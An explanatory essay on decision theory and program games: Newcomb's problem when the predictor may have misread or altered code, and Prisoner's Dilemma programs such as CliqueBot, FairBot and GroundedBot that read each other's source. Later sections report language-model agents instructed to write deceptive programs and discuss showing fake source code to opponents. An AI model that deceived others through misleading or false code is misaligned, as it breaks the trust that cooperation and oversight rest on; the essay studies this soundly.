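The dispute between halfers and thirders matters only when a faithful simulation is very unlikely. If the predictor simulates the agent faithfully with probability k and otherwise guesses, s is k/2 for halfers and k/(1 + k) for thirders. A CDT agent should one-box when s is above 1/1001. This requires k to be above about 0.002 for a halfer and above 0.001 for a thirder, which is exactly the threshold for EDT.

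Cooper and colleagues explain this agreement by building on a theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. If an agent's choice affects the outcome only through the agent itself and exact copies of it, CDT always permits the policy that looks best beforehand, provided that the agent assigns probabilities as thirders do. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors that are not exact copies but whose forecasts vary smoothly with the agent's policy. They also suggest that an agent might reasonably think it could be the prediction even if the predictor ran no simulation, on the grounds that anything sure to act as the agent does is enough like it.

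CDT permits the best policy in these cases but may permit bad ones too. In one example, a prisoner called Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who faces the same decision twice without remembering the first time. Theodora's choices tend to follow Dorothea's, but not perfectly. CDT permits Dorothea to betray her twin every time, to cooperate about 36% of the time, or to cooperate about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, and 36% is the worst. A CDT agent who expected to follow any of these three policies would see nothing to gain by changing.

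The result doesn't cover forecasts that can jump abruptly when the agent changes its policy slightly, which matters for predictors with source code. In some problems with such forecasts, no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities leads CDT to permit the best policy. Nozick's stipulation about agents that choose at random creates a jump of this kind.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

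A predictor with an imperfect simulation might run it several times and predict the majority choice. Neal works out the case of three simulations, in which the real agent and each simulated agent independently take one box with probability p.

At least two of the three simulated agents take one box with probability:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real agent then expects q × $1,000,000 from the opaque box and (1 − p) × $1,000 from the transparent one. Always taking one box gives exactly $1,000,000. But if p is slightly below 1, the agent sometimes collects the extra $1,000, and a single simulated agent that takes both boxes can't change the majority. The best value of p is about 0.99983, which gives an average of $1,000,000.08.

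A gain of eight cents is hardly worth pursuing, but its size depends on the prizes. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of a million, the best policy would be to one-box about 98.3% of the time, for an average gain of $8.43.

The agents can reach the same answer without knowing which of them is real. Each has a one in four chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. It has a three in four chance of being simulated, in which case its choice matters only if the other two simulated agents disagree. The expected loss and gain are equal at the same p of 0.99983. Neal concludes that we shouldn't think of the real and simulated agents as one person who must make a single choice, because they do better when they can sometimes choose differently.

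The same balance creates a risk for CDT agents. If each of the four is convinced that the others will take both boxes, none has a reason to take only one, since a single simulated one-boxer can't produce a majority. They can all settle on two-boxing and get $1,000, even though they would all prefer the million.

### When the predictor ran a different function

FDT recommends one-boxing because the agent's decision function also determines the forecast. If the predictor ran a different function, this reason no longer applies. An FDT agent that knows this takes both boxes, just as it smokes when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

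EDT may still recommend one box. Suppose the predictor simulated last year's version of a program, and engineers have since rewritten how it makes decisions. Records show that the old and new versions of such programs agree 80% of the time, whichever choice the new one makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. An FDT agent that regards the agreement as a mere correlation will take both boxes, because nothing it decides now would change what the old version returned.

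An FDT agent that isn't sure which function the predictor ran can use the earlier calculation, with c as the probability that the forecast depends on its own decision. The threshold for c is 0.001, so before taking both boxes, the agent would need to be more than 99.9% confident that the engineers had kept no relevant part of the old program.

FDT's reasoning differs from the argument that the agent may be the simulation, though the two are easily confused. Cooper and colleagues explain that in the simulation argument, the agent controls either the forecast or the real choice and doesn't know which, while in theories like FDT, it treats itself as controlling both at once. FDT therefore doesn't require the agent to be unsure whether it is the simulation, or to care about a separate real agent.

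### What each failure costs

The next table shows what an agent receives when one of the assumptions is false. The agent takes one box unless it learns that the forecast can't depend on its choice. Any such news arrives after the contents of the boxes are fixed, and the predictor hasn't foreseen the news.

| What happened | Forecast | Agent unaware | Agent aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
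| Understanding fails: the predictor misread the code but guessed right | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Understanding fails: the predictor misread the code and guessed wrong | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fidelity fails: the predictor simulated the agent with the wrong stored number | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Copy fails: the predictor examined an older version that took both boxes | Two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |
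| Copy fails: an engineer later made the agent take both boxes | One-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the last row, the edit makes the agent take both boxes, so being aware of the edit changes nothing. In the other rows with a failure, an agent that is aware of the failure gets $1,000 more. It can never recover a missing million, because the predictor has already decided whether to put the money in the box.

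An agent that one-boxes without knowing that a condition has failed may end up with nothing, but with k at 0.846 it has still made the better bet by EDT's standards. Wrongly concluding that the conditions have failed costs much more than missing a real failure. If the conditions hold and the predictor has foreseen this mistake, the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000.

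### A rule for spotting alterations

A programmer might try to protect an agent by giving it a rule for responding to signs of tampering. Suppose that the machine's case has a seal and the program can check whether it is broken:

```
def K(seal):
    if seal == "broken":
        return "two boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
```

The rule is part of K's code, so a predictor that has the code can read it. The predictor only needs to forecast what K will see when it checks the seal, not whether anyone will really alter K.

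Suppose a delivery driver dropped the machine and broke the seal before the examination. Nobody has altered the code, and the predictor simulates K with a broken seal. It correctly forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the rule costs K $999,000. A dishonest predictor could break the seal deliberately to save a million dollars.

Now suppose the seal is intact during the examination, and someone the predictor knows nothing about breaks it afterwards. The predictor simulated K with an intact seal and filled the box. K sees the broken seal, follows the rule by taking both boxes, and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than it would have got by taking only the filled box.

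Whether to adopt the rule depends on which kind of evidence is likelier. If f is the probability of evidence that the predictor foresees and u is the probability of evidence that it doesn't, the rule changes K's average payoff by:

u × $1,000 − f × $999,000

The rule is worth following only if unforeseen evidence is more than 999 times as likely as foreseen evidence, which is another form of the threshold for k. After seeing the broken seal, K should still take one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the predictor knew K would see it.

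A rule can meet this standard if the evidence comes from an event that nobody could have predicted from the system the predictor examined, such as a lightning strike that damages the machine. Evidence that other people can arrange is less suitable. For example, K's owner has a reason to break the seal after every examination to collect the extra $1,000, and a predictor that also examines the owner will expect this.

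The rule also works only if the alteration hasn't changed the rule itself. An engineer who can change the rest of K's code can delete the check or make K report an intact seal. Evidence is more useful if it comes from outside the agent, for example in a signed message from a chip that has detected a changed hash. But if the predictor expects that message, it is no more useful than an expected broken seal.

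### Does doubt change the problem?

A common reply is that an agent who doubts the predictor is answering a different problem from Newcomb's, in which the predictor is reliable by definition. On this view, decision theorists can settle the simple case first, just as physics students learn how objects fall in a vacuum before they learn about air resistance.

Neal's definition of the problem partly supports this reply. He requires participants to have strong enough evidence to ignore the possibility that they are wrong about the setup or the predictor's accuracy. He also requires that nothing else they know changes how accurate they expect the predictor to be, given their choice. He accepts that, read strictly, these conditions exclude even participants who don't know whether they are the simulation, because they can't be sure that the boxes are already full or empty.

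However, the problem doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss when an assumption fails, a k of 0.846 gives the predictor an accuracy of about 92% for both one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that knows this faces an ordinary Newcomb problem, in which EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. Doubts that apply equally to every agent only change the value of R.

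Private doubts are a better example of changing the problem. An agent that has found a broken seal may have reason to think the predictor is much less accurate for it than for others. Neal observes that this is easier to believe when the predictor is right 90% of the time, since you can imagine belonging to an unusual group that makes up less than 10% of the population. It is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, because you would have to belong to an exceptional 0.01%.

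Another argument for setting doubt aside is that any real disagreement must be about the case where the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, everyone agrees that two-boxing is better. If it is right, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so one-boxing looks like the easy choice.

A defender of CDT shouldn't accept this division. Once the box is full, taking one box makes the forecast right and taking both makes it wrong. So if we suppose that the forecast will be right whatever the agent does, we treat the contents of the box as depending on the choice, contrary to CDT. Dividing the decision by whether the three conditions hold is fairer, because that doesn't depend on what a deterministic agent chooses. CDT then recommends two-boxing in both cases, and EDT recommends it only when the conditions fail.

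The reply that doubt changes the problem is therefore reasonable advice about what to study first, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose and can't simply assume that nobody has edited its code.

### Is trickery likelier than perfect prediction?

A more practical objection is that anyone who saw a predictor succeed a thousand times in a row should suspect a trick. Stage magicians regularly do things that look impossible, and brain scans detailed enough to predict everyone's choices are far beyond current technology.

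A long record of success doesn't reduce this suspicion, because a good trick would produce the same record. Suppose you initially thought a trick was 100 times as likely as genuine prediction, and that either would produce a thousand correct forecasts. After seeing the forecasts, you should still think a trick is 100 times as likely. Distinguishing the two would take a different kind of evidence, such as results from trials in which participants bring their own boxes.

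But it doesn't follow that you should take both boxes. That depends on what the trick is:

| The trick | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden machinery removes the million when someone takes both boxes | One box | One box |
| The predictor invites only people whose choices are easy to predict | One box | Both boxes |
| The earlier players were accomplices, and the box's contents have nothing to do with your choice | Both boxes | Both boxes |

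Hidden machinery makes the choice a cause of what the agent receives, so even CDT recommends taking one box if the probability of such machinery is above 0.001. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the machinery exists and loses $1,000 if it doesn't. An agent that would normally take both boxes should therefore often take only one if it suspects the predictor of cheating.

Even if the earlier players were probably accomplices, a small chance of genuine prediction may be enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and accomplices are 100 times as likely. The probability of genuine prediction is then 1 in 101, almost ten times the threshold for k, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is about $8,900 higher.

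Neal also mentions a more radical suspicion. If you know that somebody can simulate your thoughts, you might doubt that there is any real participant or any money. He admits that this would be a major concern in reality, but sets it aside. It gives no reason to prefer either choice, because if there is no money, it doesn't matter how many boxes you take.

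## What happens when players in a game rely on each other's source code?

In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor reads code. When two agents can read each other's code, each has to predict an opponent that is trying to predict it. Researchers call this a program game or an open-source game, and they usually study it with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Each of two players can either take $1 or give the other player $2. Giving counts as cooperating and taking counts as defecting, so the payoffs are:

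| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $2, they get $2 | You get $0, they get $3 |
| You defect | You get $3, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, each gets $1 when they could have had $2.

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by replacing only their own program.

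The economist Preston McAfee described such a game in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Between those years, Ken Binmore modeled players as computing machines and pointed out that no machine could always predict the others, for much the same reason that no predictor can be right about program E. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the subject in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

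### Comparing text

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all arrived at the same cooperative program, often called CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == own_text():
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets $2. A player who submits anything else faces a CliqueBot that defects, and gets at most $1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

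Tennenholtz showed that players whose programs compare each other's text can also reach any possible payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to by punishing it. Suppose that two players agree on programs that make one always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60% of the time. The first gets $1.20 on average and the second gets $2.40. This unequal agreement holds because if the first player submits a different program, its opponent always defects and the first player gets $1 at most.

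CliqueBot barely has to analyze its opponent's code, but it requires the text to match its own exactly. It defects against a copy with one changed comment, just as unit 2 two-boxed when it saw unit 1's listing. Howard had already noticed that extra spaces cause the same problem. Two players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but programmers who have never spoken are unlikely to write identical programs.

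### Looking for a proof

FairBot looks at what its opponent will do instead of how its programmer wrote it:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if has_proof("opponent cooperates with FairBot"):
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) was the first paper on programs of this kind. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no proof exists that the program cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other's answer first. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it.

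If FairBot instead searched for a proof that its opponent *defects*, defected if it found one and cooperated otherwise, two copies would defect against each other by the same reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players, so the programmer has to make the program search for a proof of the better outcome.

An easier version looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For two copies, both halves of that statement describe the same program on the same input, so the proof is short and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Adding a comment or a few spaces to one copy makes the proof only slightly longer.

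No computer can search every possible proof, so FairBot as written isn't quite a program. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for bounded agents shows that two FairBots can cooperate even if each searches only proofs up to some large fixed length, and the two lengths can differ. FairBot can still defect against an opponent that would cooperate, if the opponent's code is too complicated for FairBot to prove that it would.

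### Running the opponent

A program could simply run its opponent and copy the result. Two such programs would never finish, because the first would run the second, which would run the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Here ε is 0.01:

```
def GroundedBot(opponent):
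    if random() < 0.01:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return run(opponent, own_text())
```

The function `random()` gives a number between 0 and 1. When two GroundedBots meet, one of them might run like this:

1. It draws 0.52, so it simulates its opponent.
2. The simulated opponent draws 0.31, so it simulates the first program.
3. This simulation draws 0.004 and cooperates.
4. The simulated opponent copies that answer and cooperates, and so does the original program.

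However long the chain is, it ends with a program that cooperates, and every program above copies the answer. Two GroundedBots therefore always cooperate.

The chance that the chain is still going after n draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01, that is about 37% after 100 draws and 0.004% after 1,000. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability one, although no fixed number of steps is always enough.

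To find the average length, let N be the expected number of programs that run, including the original. One program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a chain of the same expected length:

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε

With ε at 0.01, an average of 100 programs run, 99 of which are simulations. A smaller ε means a longer wait. Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that a compiler could recognize when two GroundedBots are playing each other and skip the simulations, since the answer is always "cooperate".

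But ε can't be too large either, because a player could then profit from GroundedBot's unconditional cooperation by submitting a program that always defects. That program gets $3 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. Mutual cooperation pays each player $2, so two GroundedBots are an equilibrium only if ε is at most one half.

GroundedBot needs to be able to run its opponent's code, but it doesn't need to understand the code or predict the opponent's actual choice. If the opponent uses private randomness to cooperate 70% of the time, the simulated opponent makes its own random draw and may choose differently. GroundedBot still cooperates about 70% of the time, which is enough to reward opponents for cooperating more often.

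### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that FairBot and GroundedBot cooperate with each other. The proof is shortest for the easier version of FairBot. GroundedBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates if this FairBot does, which is the statement FairBot needs to prove. CliqueBot cooperates with neither of them because their source code differs from its own.

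FairBot and GroundedBot also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although they could get $3 by defecting. On AXRP, Filan called this sad. Oesterheld replied that it depends on where the opponent came from. Nobody needs to cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But a clever player might randomly pick either an unconditional cooperator or a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. An opponent that always exploits unconditional cooperators would then lose the second program's cooperation.

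A program called PrudentBot is designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. GroundedBot can fail this second test because it cooperates with everyone at least 1% of the time. Oesterheld therefore changed the second test so that opponents pass if they defect against a program that always defects with high enough probability.

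With three players, GroundedBot would have to simulate two opponents. Each program would start two simulations 99% of the time, so the number of programs would nearly double at each level and the calculation might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program checks the first number and passes the rest of the list to its simulations. All the simulations at one level check the same number, so they stop together. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that comparing text can.

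### Simulating both agents together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which a separate device simulates both agents playing each other and shows them the result before they choose. If the device runs only one simulation, both agents still defect, because after watching it they know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next.

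If the simulated agents also have access to the device, they see simulations too. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a 1% chance of not running another simulation each time it is used. An agent that has watched five simulations can't tell whether it is real or in a sixth that someone else is watching. On average, there are 99 simulated games for each real one.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in one of the simulations. An agent that defects gains $1 if it is real. If it is simulated, it makes the real agents defect and costs its real counterpart $1. Since it is much more likely to be simulated, it does better to cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round.

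Like Neal's argument for one-boxing under CDT, this relies on agents that can't recognize a simulation and that care about what happens in reality.

### When the code may be false

All these programs rely on the opponent running the code it has shown. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that the opponent might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

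Suppose your opponent shows you the code of a program that cooperates if and only if yours does. This code is genuine with probability g; otherwise, the real program always defects. Your own code is genuine, and your opponent can read it.

- If you submit a conditional cooperator, you get $2 when the listing is genuine and nothing when it is false. Your average is g × $2 + (1 − g) × $0 = 2g dollars.
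- If you submit a program that openly defects, the genuine program defects in response and the false one defects anyway. You get $1 either way.

Conditional cooperation is better when 2g is greater than 1, so g must be above one half. This threshold is much higher than the 0.001 that was enough for one-boxing under EDT, because here the possible gain from trusting the code is no larger than the possible loss.

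In general, if mutual cooperation pays R, mutual defection pays P, and cooperating with a defector pays S, then g has to be above:

(P − S) / (R − S)

If cooperating with a defector cost you $8 instead of paying nothing, the threshold would be 9/10.

The calculation treats g as fixed, but players may be able to choose whether to lie. A player that shows a conditional cooperator's code but secretly defects gets $3 from a genuine opponent and $1 from a false one. An honest conditional cooperator gets $2 and $0 from the same opponents, so lying pays $1 more either way. If lying were free and undetectable, everyone would have a reason to do it, and g would fall until nobody trusted a listing.

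Checks such as attestation can change this. Suppose everyone else is honest, and your opponent defects if it detects a false listing, which happens with probability d. Lying earns you 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d dollars on average, compared with $2 for honesty. A check therefore has to catch more than half of false listings to deter a player who cares only about money.

### Seeing only part of an opponent

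Players may learn something about each other without any source code. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma that make their decisions in private. Each firm believes that its decision may leak and that the other firm may then change its plans. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent.

If a switch to defection leaks with probability e, and the other firm then defects too, defecting pays 3 − 2e dollars on average. This is the same calculation as for detecting false code, so cooperation is better when e is above one half. If defecting against a cooperator paid only $2.10, cooperation would be better when e is above about 9%.

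A player may cooperate because it believes its choice might be visible, even if it isn't. For instance, people may worry that their guilt will show in their faces. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, argue that such beliefs can explain many of the patterns in how people cooperate in experiments, even when defecting would earn them more.

The threshold is higher if cooperators can also look like defectors. Suppose that each program gets a report on whether its opponent is a conditional cooperator, that the report is right with probability r, and that a conditional cooperator does whatever its report recommends. Against such a program:

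- Another conditional cooperator gives away $2 with probability r and otherwise keeps $1. It also receives $2 with probability r, so it gets 1 + r dollars on average.
- An open defector always keeps $1 and receives $2 whenever the report about it is wrong, so it gets 3 − 2r.

Conditional cooperation yields a higher payoff only when r, the probability that a report is right, is above two thirds. Reports that are right 60% of the time are better than chance but not reliable enough to support cooperation.

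In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied an even more limited kind of transparency, in which agents see only a single number that measures how similar they are to each other. An agent can cooperate when the number shows that the other is similar enough, and the researchers proved that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. Such an agent resembles CliqueBot but doesn't require the other to be an exact copy. Someone still has to measure the similarity honestly.

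### Paying to simulate

Simulation may also cost money and be available to only one player. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks away because she expects Bobble to tell the AI to defect.

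Now Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. She can't simply trust Bobble to behave because of this. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by not simulating. But if she never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both choose at random:

- Bobble makes the AI defect 7% of the time. Simulating then saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which is exactly what it costs.
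- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect just 1% of the time. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so being able to simulate doesn't guarantee that she will.

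Being able to simulate can leave both players worse off. In another of their examples, two people can start a profitable business together. One of them protects the profits with a four-letter password, and the other can try to guess it and steal the money. Without simulation, guessing is too risky, so they work together and both get rich. If the second person could easily simulate the first, they could find out the password in advance. The first would expect this and refuse to start the business.

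### Agents with a private coin

Alice's simulation shows exactly what the AI will do, unless the AI bases its choice on a private coin flip, in which case she may learn only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomness can make simulation useless.

In their version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000 and reveals only how likely the robot is to cooperate. Their argument goes as follows:

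1. Suppose that Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it.
2. He can keep lowering the figure until trusting the robot is barely worthwhile for Alice. That happens at 100/120, or about 83.3%.
3. At that point Alice's expected profit from trusting the robot is zero, so she can't recover the $2,000 she paid to simulate it.
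4. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to submit a cooperative robot, and she walks away.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose to trust the robot only partly, for smaller gains and losses. In the paper's example, full trust is better for her than partial trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below that figure. Alice can then make enough profit to pay for the simulation, if its cost is low.

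Randomness that a simulator can't predict can also help. If the person in the business example picks the password at random, a partner who learns only the probabilities doesn't learn the password. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where a player needs privacy, this limited kind of simulation leads to better results than perfect prediction.

### Language models that read and write the programs

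In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. They gave the models 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They ran the programs to get the correct answers.

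The most accurate model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so its accuracy didn't depend mainly on helpful names. Most models did much better when they reasoned step by step, with one going from 40% to 80%. The models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers.

These results are good for models that only read the code, and newer models may well do better. But the question covered only how each program treats one very simple opponent. A model that answers it correctly might still fail to predict how the program would respond to an opponent that defects in the third round.

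In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where two players collect colored coins on a grid. In each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception when it helped.

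Only the agents that the researchers had told to deceive regularly wrote programs designed to mislead, according to another language model's classification of the programs. Those agents did not score much higher than their opponents. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage of the game, and later relied more on the opponent's past behavior.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of cooperative agents or a population of deceptive ones could last.

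The experiment provides little evidence about false listings, because agents could write misleading code but couldn't show one program and run another. The experiment also used only one model to write the programs, and other models might deceive more or less often without being instructed to.

Human programmers have written misleading code too. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalled a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs relied on the same kind of text search as the programs in Filan's tournament. He thinks the winner included the words those programs searched for and defected anyway.

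### How realistic is mutual transparency?

Oesterheld regards program games as a fairly literal model of how organizations might use AI systems. For example, a charity could publish the code that determines how much it gives to other charities, and the others could run that code before deciding what to do. But he notes that the charity could keep its code secret, and then none of these results would apply.

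Filan pointed out that computer programs already play valuable games against each other, for instance when they trade shares. Oesterheld answered that trading is usually close to zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so firms don't want competitors to know how their programs work. Kovařík and colleagues similarly found that in a zero-sum game only the player doing the simulating can benefit. Auctions are more open because the seller announces the rule that decides who wins, though bidders still keep their methods to themselves.

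Oesterheld thinks governments and other institutions are a better human comparison than individual people, who are much less transparent. He takes the example from a paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell. A government has a constitution and published laws, and another government could learn more by studying the people who work there. A policy of never negotiating with terrorists is a little like a line of source code.

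This comparison supports partial transparency better than it supports program equilibrium. Other governments can learn something about what a country will do from its published laws, but officials can interpret those laws in unexpected ways or ignore them, and nobody can simulate a government to check. The calculations for leaks and unreliable reports seem closer to that situation than CliqueBot or FairBot are.

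Even if players have an AI system's true source code, the system may be too complicated to prove much about. Oesterheld likes the proof-based programs but wonders which real programs they could handle, and neural networks may be especially difficult. Filan thinks of the proofs as standing in for well-founded beliefs about the other player, though he isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that aren't proven.
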